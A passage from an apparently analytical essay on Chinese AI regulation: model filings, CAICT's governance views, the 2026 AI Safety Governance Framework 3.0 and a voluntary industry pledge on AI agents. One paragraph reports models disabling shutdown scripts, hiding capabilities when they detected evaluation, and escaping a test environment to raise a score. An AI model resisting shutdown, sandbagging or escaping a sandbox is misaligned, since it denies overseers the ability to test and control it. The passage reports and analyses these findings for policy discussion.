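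Small firms have some relief, since they can experiment without filing as long as they don't offer their services to the public, and the Measures provide for lighter or heavier supervision according to risk. A certificate may even help a start-up more than a large company, because a hospital already knows of Alibaba but needs some other reason to trust an unfamiliar firm. Whether these advantages make up for the burden of compliance is an empirical question. The 302 filings are evidence that the system let a sizeable market develop, but that figure leaves out any small companies that gave up before filing.

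Companies of every size also need predictable rules. In *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), written with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT argued that one-off approval in advance cannot keep up with AI and that regulators need "agile governance", adjusting as the technology changes. It is probably right about the technology, but companies struggle to plan for rules that keep changing, and known duties were supposed to be half of what governance offers them. A workable compromise is to keep the general duties stable and update the technical guidance often, though this would still be easier for large companies, which have more staff to read the updates.

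### Agents and loss of control

In 2026 official policy looked beyond what helps industry. On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable (魏, 周, 刘 et al., *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, Xinhua, 2026). In September a national standards committee (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会) adopted this wording in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (*人工智能安全治理框架3.0*, 2026), the third edition in three years. The committee works under the CAC's guidance, and the framework offers principles and technical advice rather than law.

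The framework makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), but in the same sentence, risk prevention is the starting point and goal of the work, so it is less clear that innovation ranks first than the slogan suggests. The committee recommends tolerating mistakes in new applications, including through regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under supervision, while acting promptly against dangers to the public, national security or human survival. A 2026 commentary in 经济日报, *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* ("Escorting AI industry innovation with safety governance"), interpreted the framework much as CAICT would.

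That reading leaves out the committee's warning that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. The argument from trust cannot support this rule, because it justifies a safety measure only while that measure is profitable. The principle would forbid a company from letting a model improve itself with less supervision, even if the company profited and its customers were delighted with the results.

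The framework also describes behaviour that undermines testing. Some models have changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being evaluated and hid their capabilities, and one broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to raise its score. CAICT had described similar findings in January, including an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A certificate means little if a model behaves well only during the test. This problem goes deeper than lenient testing, because an entirely independent laboratory would face it too.

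CAICT's suggestions include disguised tests and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. In its report on the Shanghai forum, 经济参考报 predicted that identity checks, limits on permissions, audits and real-time response would become important for supporting agents in use. If that is right, much of the assurance work will move from testing before launch to supervision afterwards, and a "trusted" label from a conference will be worth less for an agent than for an ordinary cloud service.

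In November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary industry pledge on AI agents. The pledge, described in 崔's (2026) Science and Technology Daily article *智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, contains eight measures. The signatories promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents during operation and automatically cut them off if they behave abnormally. The dangers they name include loss of control over an agent's behaviour, leaks of private data and agents that exceed their permissions.

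The pledge also aims to help agents from different companies find one another and work together. Easier connections make agents more useful, but they also let a faulty or hijacked agent reach more systems. Ao told Cui that such links between platforms are still in technical trials, so the companies have time to build in safeguards before the risk becomes large. He also said the system will need a publicly credible organisation to manage agents' identities. CAICT would be an obvious candidate, which would add to its several roles.

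The pledge is voluntary, but compulsory rules may follow. According to 赵, the party's cyberspace commission recently issued a national plan that would extend assessment and filing to agents, models that run on users' devices, and services that imitate human companions.

He Baohong's traced talk, as reported, does not mention self-improving AI, agents that escape control or models that cheat on tests. This does not show that he is indifferent to these risks. The talk was about where to put data centres, and a reporter with one paragraph would probably have left out any remark he made about runaway agents.
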